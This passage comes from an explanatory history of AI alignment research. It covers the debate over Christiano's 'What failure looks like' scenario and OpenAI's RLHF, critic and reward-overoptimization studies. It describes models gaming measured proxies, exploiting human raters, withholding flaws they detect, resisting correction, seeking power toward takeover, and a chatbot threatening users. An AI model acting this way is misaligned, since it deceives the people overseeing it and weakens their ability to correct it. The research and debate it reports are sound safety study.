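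The researcher Carl Shulman thought Christiano's mild phrasing invited such misreadings. Readers could conclude that no robot army ever seizes control, although by that point every effective army would be robotic. Christiano conceded a miscommunication about how the story ends, but he defended leaving the armies out of Part I. He thought developers could probably build AI that really does avoid killing people, even with a straightforward method in which the AI does whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. When things have gone wrong, he wrote, those videos "still look fine," because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans.

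Shulman answered by quoting Christiano's 2018 unaligned benchmark, in which the AI tampers with the sensors. Christiano replied that he was now describing the failures he found most likely, where people have solved enough of the problem to prevent the most obvious disasters. He argued that most plans to corrupt a camera go through earlier stages with hints of corruption, and that a weaker AI could recognize these and give them a low score. He expected this defense to break down eventually, but quite late.

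Part I describes a harder problem than the one with the robot hand, which fooled evaluators only because the image was flat. In Part I, the images can be accurate. An investor watching a video of a busy office can't tell whether the work there serves any purpose the investor cares about, and a sharper video wouldn't help.

Christiano also conceded that "Part I is misleading" about time. He expected AI to become capable of causing a catastrophe only shortly before an explosion of technological change, so the period he described might look very brief to an onlooker. He guessed that a robot takeover would follow within about a year. If AI has built a shell of solar collectors around the sun by 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He thought the last sentence of Part I, in which people spread through the stars while their values become one weak force among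 many, was the most misleading.

Christiano had concentrated on this short period because he thought it held the last chances to avoid disaster. He also thought that people who picture killer robots underestimate the problem, because they look for a goal that would stop AI from killing everyone and are too easily satisfied when they find one. These are good reasons, but they are hard to reconcile with the post's introduction, where he warns of a "slow-rolling catastrophe."

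### Institutions that already chase numbers

Tobias Baumann, another researcher, objected that people and organizations have always pursued what is easy to measure. He called the problems in the post perennial and saw no particular reason to expect AI to make them worse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought society already seemed to have lost most of its ability to pursue anything that can't be measured quickly, so he asked whether Christiano was describing the future at all.

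The police example has a real precedent. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year's figures showed an 80 percent fall in reported crime in New York, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Under pressure to improve the numbers, officers failed to record crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. Because police departments had introduced other successful reforms at the same time, Clarke thinks it plausible that this pressure made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

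CompStat supports Baumann as well as Christiano. The proxy diverged from the goal, but crime still fell a great deal and the false reporting came to light. Clarke suggests that such tampering may be harder to catch in AI systems, because their decisions are harder for people to understand. Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, disagreed in part. He thought that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual employees with AI needn't make an institution more opaque, although replacing the whole institution with a single system probably would.

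People have often corrected a bad objective quickly. George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for finding the best combination of things under given constraints, once used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. But Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and anyone could see the advice was absurd. Christiano's argument concerns AI that acts in the world and makes mistakes people can't see, so the many harmless cases like Dantzig's are weak evidence against it.

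Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later wrote a long critique of Part I, doubted that competition would force institutions to hand over so much. He noted that the largest technology companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, and that governments regulate finance and medicine heavily to prevent much smaller dangers. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming fiercer competition. He argued that AI would make measurable goals easier to reach, so organizations that pursue them would do better and gradually control more of the world's resources. Ngo objected that a company that cares only about growing its revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that wants sustainable growth. Christiano answered that long-term survival and total earnings are measurable too.

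That is true, but measuring them takes years, so nobody can train an AI on them by rapid trial and error. The argument therefore depends on AI that learns from short-term results and then pursues similar goals over much longer periods. Christiano agreed that his post had glossed over this.

### Whether capable AI would still pursue what people measured

Baumann had also objected in 2019 that an AI with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, just as people do. Christiano agreed that advanced AI needn't favor measurable goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming the bias toward measurable goals would in some sense require "solving alignment."

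Ngo developed the point. He had read Part I as a story about narrow AI tools, each pushing up one number without any wider plan, and he thought such tools couldn't do the damage Christiano described. To keep reported crime low against determined opposition, for example, an AI would have to stop surveys from revealing the truth and overcome objections from the police. An AI capable of that would reason roughly as well as a person, and could presumably learn what "make the city safer" means.

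But Christiano hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness. The AI in Part I may understand exactly what it is doing. It is people who use trial and error, because they don't understand how the systems work and so choose among them by their results. After this exchange, Ngo added a note to his critique saying he seemed to have misread the post and no longer fully endorsed that section. He told Christiano he was now much more sympathetic to the argument.

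Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what an AI would learn. Suppose developers train an AI to follow instructions and reward it according to the ratings of the person who gave them. It might learn to do what the person meant, or whatever the person would rate highly. These usually lead to the same behavior in training, but doing what the person would rate highly scores better when the AI has a chance to fool them. Ngo thought an AI would more naturally learn to do what the person meant, because during most of its training it can see the instructions but isn't good at fooling anyone, and early on it may not even have a concept of ratings. Christiano thought models were already starting to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them.

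Ngo also hoped that people would detect a bad system from evidence that takes longer to gather. Developers can use only quick, easily collected feedback in training, but once a powerful AI is in use, thousands of people might study its effects for years. An AI that had never trained on those studies would have had little practice at fooling the people who run them. Christiano answered with a generous hypothetical. Suppose developers train an AI on how people rate its work after a week and check it against their ratings after a year, but want work that people would still rate highly after a century. Developers would keep adjusting the AI until it passed both tests, and it could still produce work that people would not rate highly after a century.

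Christiano's estimates were less gloomy than his story. He would argue to pessimists that people who really tried had at least a 25 or 50 percent chance of getting AI to learn something like helpfulness, and to optimists that the chance was no more than 50 or 75 percent. Neither he nor Ngo had evidence that could settle the matter. Ngo's point about slow feedback makes the story less likely, because people who get a second and better look at a system can correct more than Part I suggests, though only if that look reveals the harm.

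### Whether people could repair the damage

Shah expected people to solve even the problem in Part I by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Shulman thought the situation in Part I was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought, they would go on to lose almost all control.

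A commenter called SoerenMind questioned this hope. AI that is only roughly aligned may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment, so people would have to check its proposals. But if they could check work that difficult, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. Time may also be short. Christiano told Ngo that large investment in the problem might not come until five or ten years before explosive technological change. Even a billion dollars a year might mostly fund people working on irrelevant things.

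Clarke spent about 70 hours examining this step, because the original post doesn't make clear why the damage would be permanent. He reconstructed Part I as an argument in which people give AI more and more influence over society, the proxies then come apart from what people want, and by that time nobody can take the influence back. He suggested five reasons why they couldn't:

- Companies and governments that refuse to use AI fall behind those that use it, so nobody wants to stop alone.
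- People who profit from the AI lobby against restrictions.
- The available statistics keep improving, which makes it hard to argue that anything is wrong.
- Society comes to depend on AI, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace it.
- AI systems resist correction, because correction would lower their scores.

His closest historical parallel is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and tools, since tribes with guns devastated those without them in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the British had a large share of the power over the country's future. Shah found the parallel surprisingly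 good, and thought dependence on AI and resistance from AI were the most important of the five reasons.

But the Māori lost control to people who had aims of their own and fought for them. The first four reasons explain why a society would keep using AI, but not why it could never improve that AI. A city that can't give up electricity can still replace a power station. The damage would be much harder to undo if the AI itself resisted, and how strongly an AI resists depends on its goals. Clarke imagines a police AI that tries only to minimize complaints before the end of each day. It has no reason to run a long campaign against complaining, though it might better protect people who don't complain.

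Christiano came to see the two parts of his post as closely connected. In a later comment, which a reader copied under the original post, he wrote that he considers catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" to be a kind of misaligned power-seeking, or another way of describing it. He thought the problem would become permanent mainly through power-seeking. Without it, AI might still be bad at helping people with things like better government, but he regarded that as a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of an education system. On this view, poor measurement helps explain how AI comes to have the wrong goals and why people are slow to notice, but it doesn't by itself explain why they could never recover.

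Gradual loss of control remained his default picture. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who can't find out why or whom to hold responsible. He imagined 10 billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems about as capable as humans. People who disliked the result would have nobody else who could do the work as efficiently, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* likewise describes the most likely danger as a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

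It is less clear how bad such a world would be. Clarke lists possibilities that range from slow extinction to people living worthwhile lives while AI pursues fairly good proxies. He thought Christiano had in mind a world better than today's, where human values are only one force among many and people can use perhaps 1 percent of the resources they might have had. Christiano told Filan that misalignment makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, including the chance that misalignment never happens, and that a complete failure would make it close to 100 percent worse. Clarke's reading and Christiano's estimates are compatible if one compares the outcome with everything humanity might have achieved. But a reader who cares mainly about the lives of people alive today could accept all of Part I and be much less alarmed by it.

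### What the post recommends

Christiano recommends hardly any research in the post. In Part II, he says it may help to avoid training a whole system at once only on its final results, because people would then understand more of how it reasons. He also says there that people might need a large and expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. The post doesn't mention amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling, and it doesn't propose experiments on existing models.

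Part I gives a reason to want such methods, because people who could judge more kinds of work would have to rely less on crude proxies. But it supports other responses equally well, such as keeping AI out of law enforcement or studying how models work inside. Clarke, for instance, concluded that governments should prepare to act on early warnings, and that researchers should write down in advance what those warnings would look like.

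LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, promoted it to readers. A year later, Shah wrote that he found the post's stories much more compelling than other descriptions of the future. Ngo went back to Part II for examples of what influence-seeking AI might do, found them too vague to use and lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano supplied more detail in a 2021 story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story." Wei Dai worried instead that a vivid story would stick in readers' minds and make them think it described the main or only danger from AI.

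The phrase "you get what you measure" stayed in use. The funder Open Philanthropy later cited the post, and *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* uses the phrase as a category for most of the work that AI companies do to align language models, mainly with RLHF. This is odd, since the high ratings that RLHF trains for are themselves a proxy of the kind Part I warns about. RLHF is older than the post, so the category shows how people later organized the field, not why the research began.

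## 2019 to 2022: OpenAI trains language models on human judgments

Between 2019 and 2022, a team at OpenAI applied RLHF to language models, which learn to write by predicting text. The team first trained models to write summaries that people liked, then tried to help people judge work that is hard to check. Christiano led the team for part of this time. In January 2023, he explained why he had worked on RLHF.

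He wrote that by 2015 he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the highly rated ones. He expected trouble because "evaluating consequences is hard" and because a treacherous turn could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they weren't interested in these deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to prepare for methods such as amplification, which also learn from expensive judgments.

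Christiano wrote this years after the events, but it fits what he published in 2018. It also shows that the language work began before "What failure looks like." In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it wasn't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time, hoping to start with RLHF and move on to debate. In 2018 Irving set up a larger team to train language models on human feedback.

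Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. When Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, Jan Leike replaced him. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Each of the three leaders had been first author on a 2018 paper, Irving on debate, Christiano on amplification and Leike on recursive reward modeling.

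### Summaries that mostly copied

The team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. They paid people, called labelers, to read a piece of text and choose the best of four continuations or summaries, then used RLHF to train GPT-2 on these choices.

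This worked well for style. After about 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerful text and 86 percent for vivid description. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results looked even better. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles.

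But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying only the first three sentences of the text.

Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The researchers had told labelers to penalize false statements but hadn't mentioned copying, so copying was an easy way for the model to follow the instructions.

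Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, since this let them work faster. Labelers also often disagreed with the researchers. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38 percent of the time, while two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time.

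The copying was a small failure of the same kind as the robot hand, caused by the limits of what people could measure, and more judgments from the same labelers would have reinforced it. The researchers noticed it because anyone can compare a summary with a short article. A summary of an entire scientific field would have been harder to check.

In another mishap, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever labelers rated worst. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

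### Better summaries, and then worse ones

For the next project, the team supervised its labelers much more closely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback on their work, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made mistakes easier to catch. Labelers now agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

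The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. The team's larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did even better, partly because its summaries were longer, but people still preferred them about 65 percent of the time after the researchers corrected for length.

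Some of these human-written summaries were poor, since Reddit users had written them quickly at the end of their own posts. Beating them shows that training on people's judgments can make a model's summaries better than the examples it learned to imitate, but not that the model summarized better than a careful person would.

The team then tested how hard one could push against the reward model. During training, the model's reward for writing a summary $y$ of a post $x$ was

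$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the probability that the model would have written the summary before reinforcement learning, and $\pi$ is the probability that it writes it now. If the summary has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is about $4.6\beta$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from its earlier behavior to get a higher score.

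Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with different values of $\beta$ against an early reward model and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less and less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

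In one of the worst summaries, for a post about a broken fridge, the model wrote that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair," and finished with "pls halp." It used many of the same misspelled phrases for posts about jobs, roommates and girlfriends. A reader could still tell roughly what each post was about.

Labelers disliked the nonsense, so the team could reduce it by stopping training earlier or collecting fresh comparisons. To reduce the copying, which labelers liked, the team had to change how labelers judged. The curve in which quality rises and then falls shows a reward model failing to predict human judgments, but it provides little evidence about what happens when those judgments are wrong. Ajeya Cotra still found the project a useful example for her 2021 proposal to align narrowly superhuman models.

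Stiennon and colleagues say longer-term worries partly motivated their work. A summary that makes up facts is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI to help people do so, citing the amplification paper.

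### From summaries to products and whole books

The team's work then went in two directions. Some members began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to follow a broad range of instructions, many of them from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. Labelers found that the new models gave more appropriate answers and more reliably obeyed explicit constraints in an instruction.

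The InstructGPT paper cites Leike's 2018 plan when it states the aim of making a model act as its user intends. But the labelers worked without the AI assistants that recursive reward modeling calls for, so the citation doesn't show that this method shaped the experiment.

Others worked on tasks where people do need assistants. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. A person who judges a summary of a novel normally has to read the novel, and the researchers estimated that this would make each judgment more than 50 times as expensive. They used a simpler procedure:

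1. A program cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarizes each one. Labelers can check these summaries against the text.
2. The program joins several summaries together, and the model summarizes them in turn. Labelers check the new summary only against the summaries it came from.
3. The model repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.

If each step shortens the text to a seventh of its length, three steps reduce a 100,000-word novel to about 290 words. The same model wrote the summaries at every level, and it learned from both human-written summaries and human comparisons of summaries.

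To test it, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15 percent received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than human ones and often read like lists of events.

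Mistakes accumulated, as Leike had feared in 2018 that they might. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A labeler who reads only the later summaries has no way to notice the mistake.

The method also can't easily recognize a clue in a mystery novel that becomes important 200 pages later, or resentment that builds through details too small to include in any chapter summary. More training on the higher levels didn't help. A model trained on only the first part of each book did about as well as one trained on whole books, and the last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it.

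Wu and colleagues say their method counts as recursive reward modeling if one sees the lower summaries as help for the person judging the higher ones. This is fair, but the help was limited because the program always divided the book the same way, so neither the model nor the labelers had to work out which questions to ask about it. The experiment shows that people can train a model on a task that would take them too long to check, but it didn't test a task they wouldn't understand.

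### Training models to criticize

Leike's team next tried giving human judges an AI critic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had a model summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and then point out flaws in summaries. They feared that a model might learn to make mistakes its judges tend to miss, and hoped that an equally capable critic would point them out.

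In the main experiment, labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt or edit them. Those with help found about 50 percent more flaws. Labelers found something wrong with 54 percent of the summaries written by the model when they worked alone and 78 percent with help. Their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

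The researchers checked whether the helped labelers had just accepted bad criticisms. They had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, and those with help found it 45 percent of the time. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 73 percent of the unassisted criticisms and 71 percent of the assisted ones valid, so the model's help didn't noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

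This is good evidence that a critic can help, but the task was fairly easy. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes for a summary and could have read the passage more carefully. Most of the extra flaws were also minor. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The researchers also asked whether a model reports all the flaws it can detect. They had the model write two answers to the same question and tried two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model criticized both answers, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If choosing by the model's estimates yields better answers than choosing by its criticisms, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't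 report.

For summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than its criticisms did, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but they also got better at recognizing bad answers. Among the artificial tasks, estimates did better than criticisms on logic puzzles and worse on addition and reading questions.

A model could show this gap without hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes, and mark the answer down without finding a mistake. Still, a critic that can't identify the flaw isn't much use to the person it is meant to help. The researchers cite a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu for the possibility that this is a core difficulty of alignment.

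They hadn't yet used the criticisms to train a better summarizer, but they proposed doing so as a next step toward recursive reward modeling. After that, they proposed training critics that help people judge other critics.

### How overoptimization grows

In October 2022 Gao and colleagues returned to the rise and fall in quality that the summary project had found. Measuring it would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

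They measured how far optimization had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The first formula is for writing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's flaws eventually pull quality down. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in the summary project.)

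With best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Doubling the distance by sampling takes many more answers, because the divergence is only $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If quality peaked at the best of 100 answers, one would have to choose among about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, since each step of training starts from an already changed model.

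Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-$n$ sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models withstood more optimization. More comparisons generally helped too, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The researchers found no similarly simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, a question Aouad and colleagues took up in 2026.

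Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. This is mildly reassuring, because the more capable model might have exploited the reward model's flaws sooner, but they tried only two sizes. They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

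Collecting fresh comparisons should also help. If developers divide the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances simply add up.

Some developers later stopped using a separate reward model and trained language models directly on the comparisons, but the problem remained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judges the answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse.

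The gold model is the main strength of the 2022 experiment because it made precise measurement affordable, and the main weakness because it was right by definition. Gao and colleagues say that they therefore left out cases where labelers choose something that only appears to be what they want, and give the robot hand as their example. They mention recursive reward modeling as one approach to that problem. Their formulas describe how well a reward model stands in for its judges, and don't cover judges who can't tell good work from bad.

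### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu brought this research together in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI planned to improve RLHF, train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and eventually have AI do alignment research itself.

OpenAI didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. RLHF assumes that people can judge a model's work accurately, and OpenAI expected this to fail for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large body of code. Models might then learn to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave this worry about measurement as the reason for the second part of its plan, where it named recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification as ways to address the problem. Its main work at the time was based on recursive reward modeling.

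The third part depended on the second. OpenAI hoped to hand almost all alignment research to AI, with people mainly reviewing the results. It expected reviewing to be much easier than doing the research, especially with AI help. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a more modest goal than solving alignment completely, because the team only needed to align a system that could make faster alignment progress than people.

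But Leike's 2018 paper had only assumed that judging is easier than producing, and Saunders and colleagues warned in June 2022 that this isn't always true. In their example, checking a proposed solution to climate change may require answering hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on what the climate will do. Alignment research could be similar if the only way to learn whether a proposal works is to try it on a dangerous system.

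OpenAI listed several weaknesses of its own plan. AI assistants might amplify their own subtle biases, and the plan gave too little weight to robustness and to studying how models work internally. In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike had also conceded that a system that could help with alignment might be very similar to one that speeds up AI in general even more.

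### CriticGPT

OpenAI continued the work on critics with a stronger model and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which Leike had led with Ilya Sutskever. Leike was also an author, though he had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

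A critic is hard to train when nobody knows which errors it should find. The team therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. To avoid obvious bugs, the programmers checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful criticism from one that was merely convincing. The team used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these rankings.

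CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although they typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also reported trivial or imaginary problems more often. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

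The team also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the criticism. In 24 percent of these cases, the person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second labelers checked supposedly flawless answers without criticisms, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since people reviewed only the answers it had flagged, but the critic did find hundreds of errors that labelers had missed.

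McAleese and colleagues called criticism only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and they didn't know whether it would work for later steps. They didn't train a new ChatGPT on the improved judgments because it would have been expensive. Instead, they assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models. That seems likely, but a critic that consistently misses certain problems could pass those blind spots on to every model trained on its reviews.

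### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

By 2023 some people who worried about AI thought that RLHF had made matters worse. Their first objection was that it hides problems, because it trains models not to do things that look bad but leaves harmful actions that look fine. If obvious misbehavior disappears, developers may feel safe and never look for a deeper solution.

Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak judges and have better judges check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of the failures that worried him, such as a model that misleads the people who supervise it. He also doubted that developers who couldn't use RLHF would look for deep solutions, and thought they would find another quick fix or adopt RLHF later.

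The reply is convincing about research, since the team learned something from the copying summarizers that it could not have learned by argument. It is less convincing about companies in a hurry to release a product. A researcher may train a model with weak judges to study the failure, but a company whose customers are happy has little reason to study it.

The other main objection was that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems sooner. Christiano thought this effect was small. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would make people underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up.

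Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, strongly disagreed. ChatGPT had just become enormously popular, and he believed RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had an effect similar to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, because companies could now stop them from saying embarrassing things.

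Christiano answered that ChatGPT was popular because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it much easier to try. He added that most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He said the comparisons he had seen between an OpenAI model that learned by imitation and a similar one trained with RLHF showed real but modest differences.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka counted all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent to that total. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka worried most about the number of companies now racing each other, an effect that is hard to express in weeks.

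Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023, as evidence that imitation alone couldn't produce a product fit to sell. The argument relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as it did. The case can't settle much without better evidence of how Microsoft trained the chatbot. But Habryka seems right that average quality is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is fit to sell, because one that is usually good but occasionally threatens people is hard to sell.

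### What would have happened anyway

Companies would probably have turned to RLHF eventually to make better products. Christiano thought so, and pointed out that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that the only other lab with a similar system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. But in 2019 a separate group had also used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer on human ratings, as Ziegler and colleagues noted at the time. So the idea didn't depend on one team's worries, though that team may well have made it practical earlier.

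Product needs explain much less of the work on helping people evaluate model outputs. A company that sells summaries has little reason to pay people to write misleading ones, or to measure whether a model detects flaws that it doesn't report. Saunders and colleagues did both because they feared that models would learn to exploit the people judging them. Wu and colleagues chose novels because they wanted to study tasks that people struggle to evaluate. CriticGPT could have been built for either reason, since better checks on code help both safety research and a coding product.

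There is little sign that Christiano's 2019 story prompted any of this. Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano, published their paper six months after the story. They cited the papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling but not the story, and McAleese and colleagues didn't cite it either. The team's own leaders, who had written the 2018 plans, were a better source for the same worry.

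Christiano found one argument against his early work fairly compelling. He had expected debate and methods that split up tasks to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but both needed models roughly 100 times as large. Most of the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible therefore had to wait for larger models, and by then other people might have developed RLHF anyway.

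## 2021: the proposal to align narrowly superhuman models

OpenAI's summary project had trained a model to write better summaries than the people it learned from, but labelers could still judge its work. In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy proposed research on models with more knowledge than the people judging them. Her post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), begins with the example of asking GPT-3 for health advice. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to continue whatever text it received, so it might answer a question about an illness by imitating one of those strangers.

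Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 does could get it to give its best advice, and how they could tell whether it had. They can't tell from their own ratings, since someone who knows little medicine may rate confident advice above correct advice.

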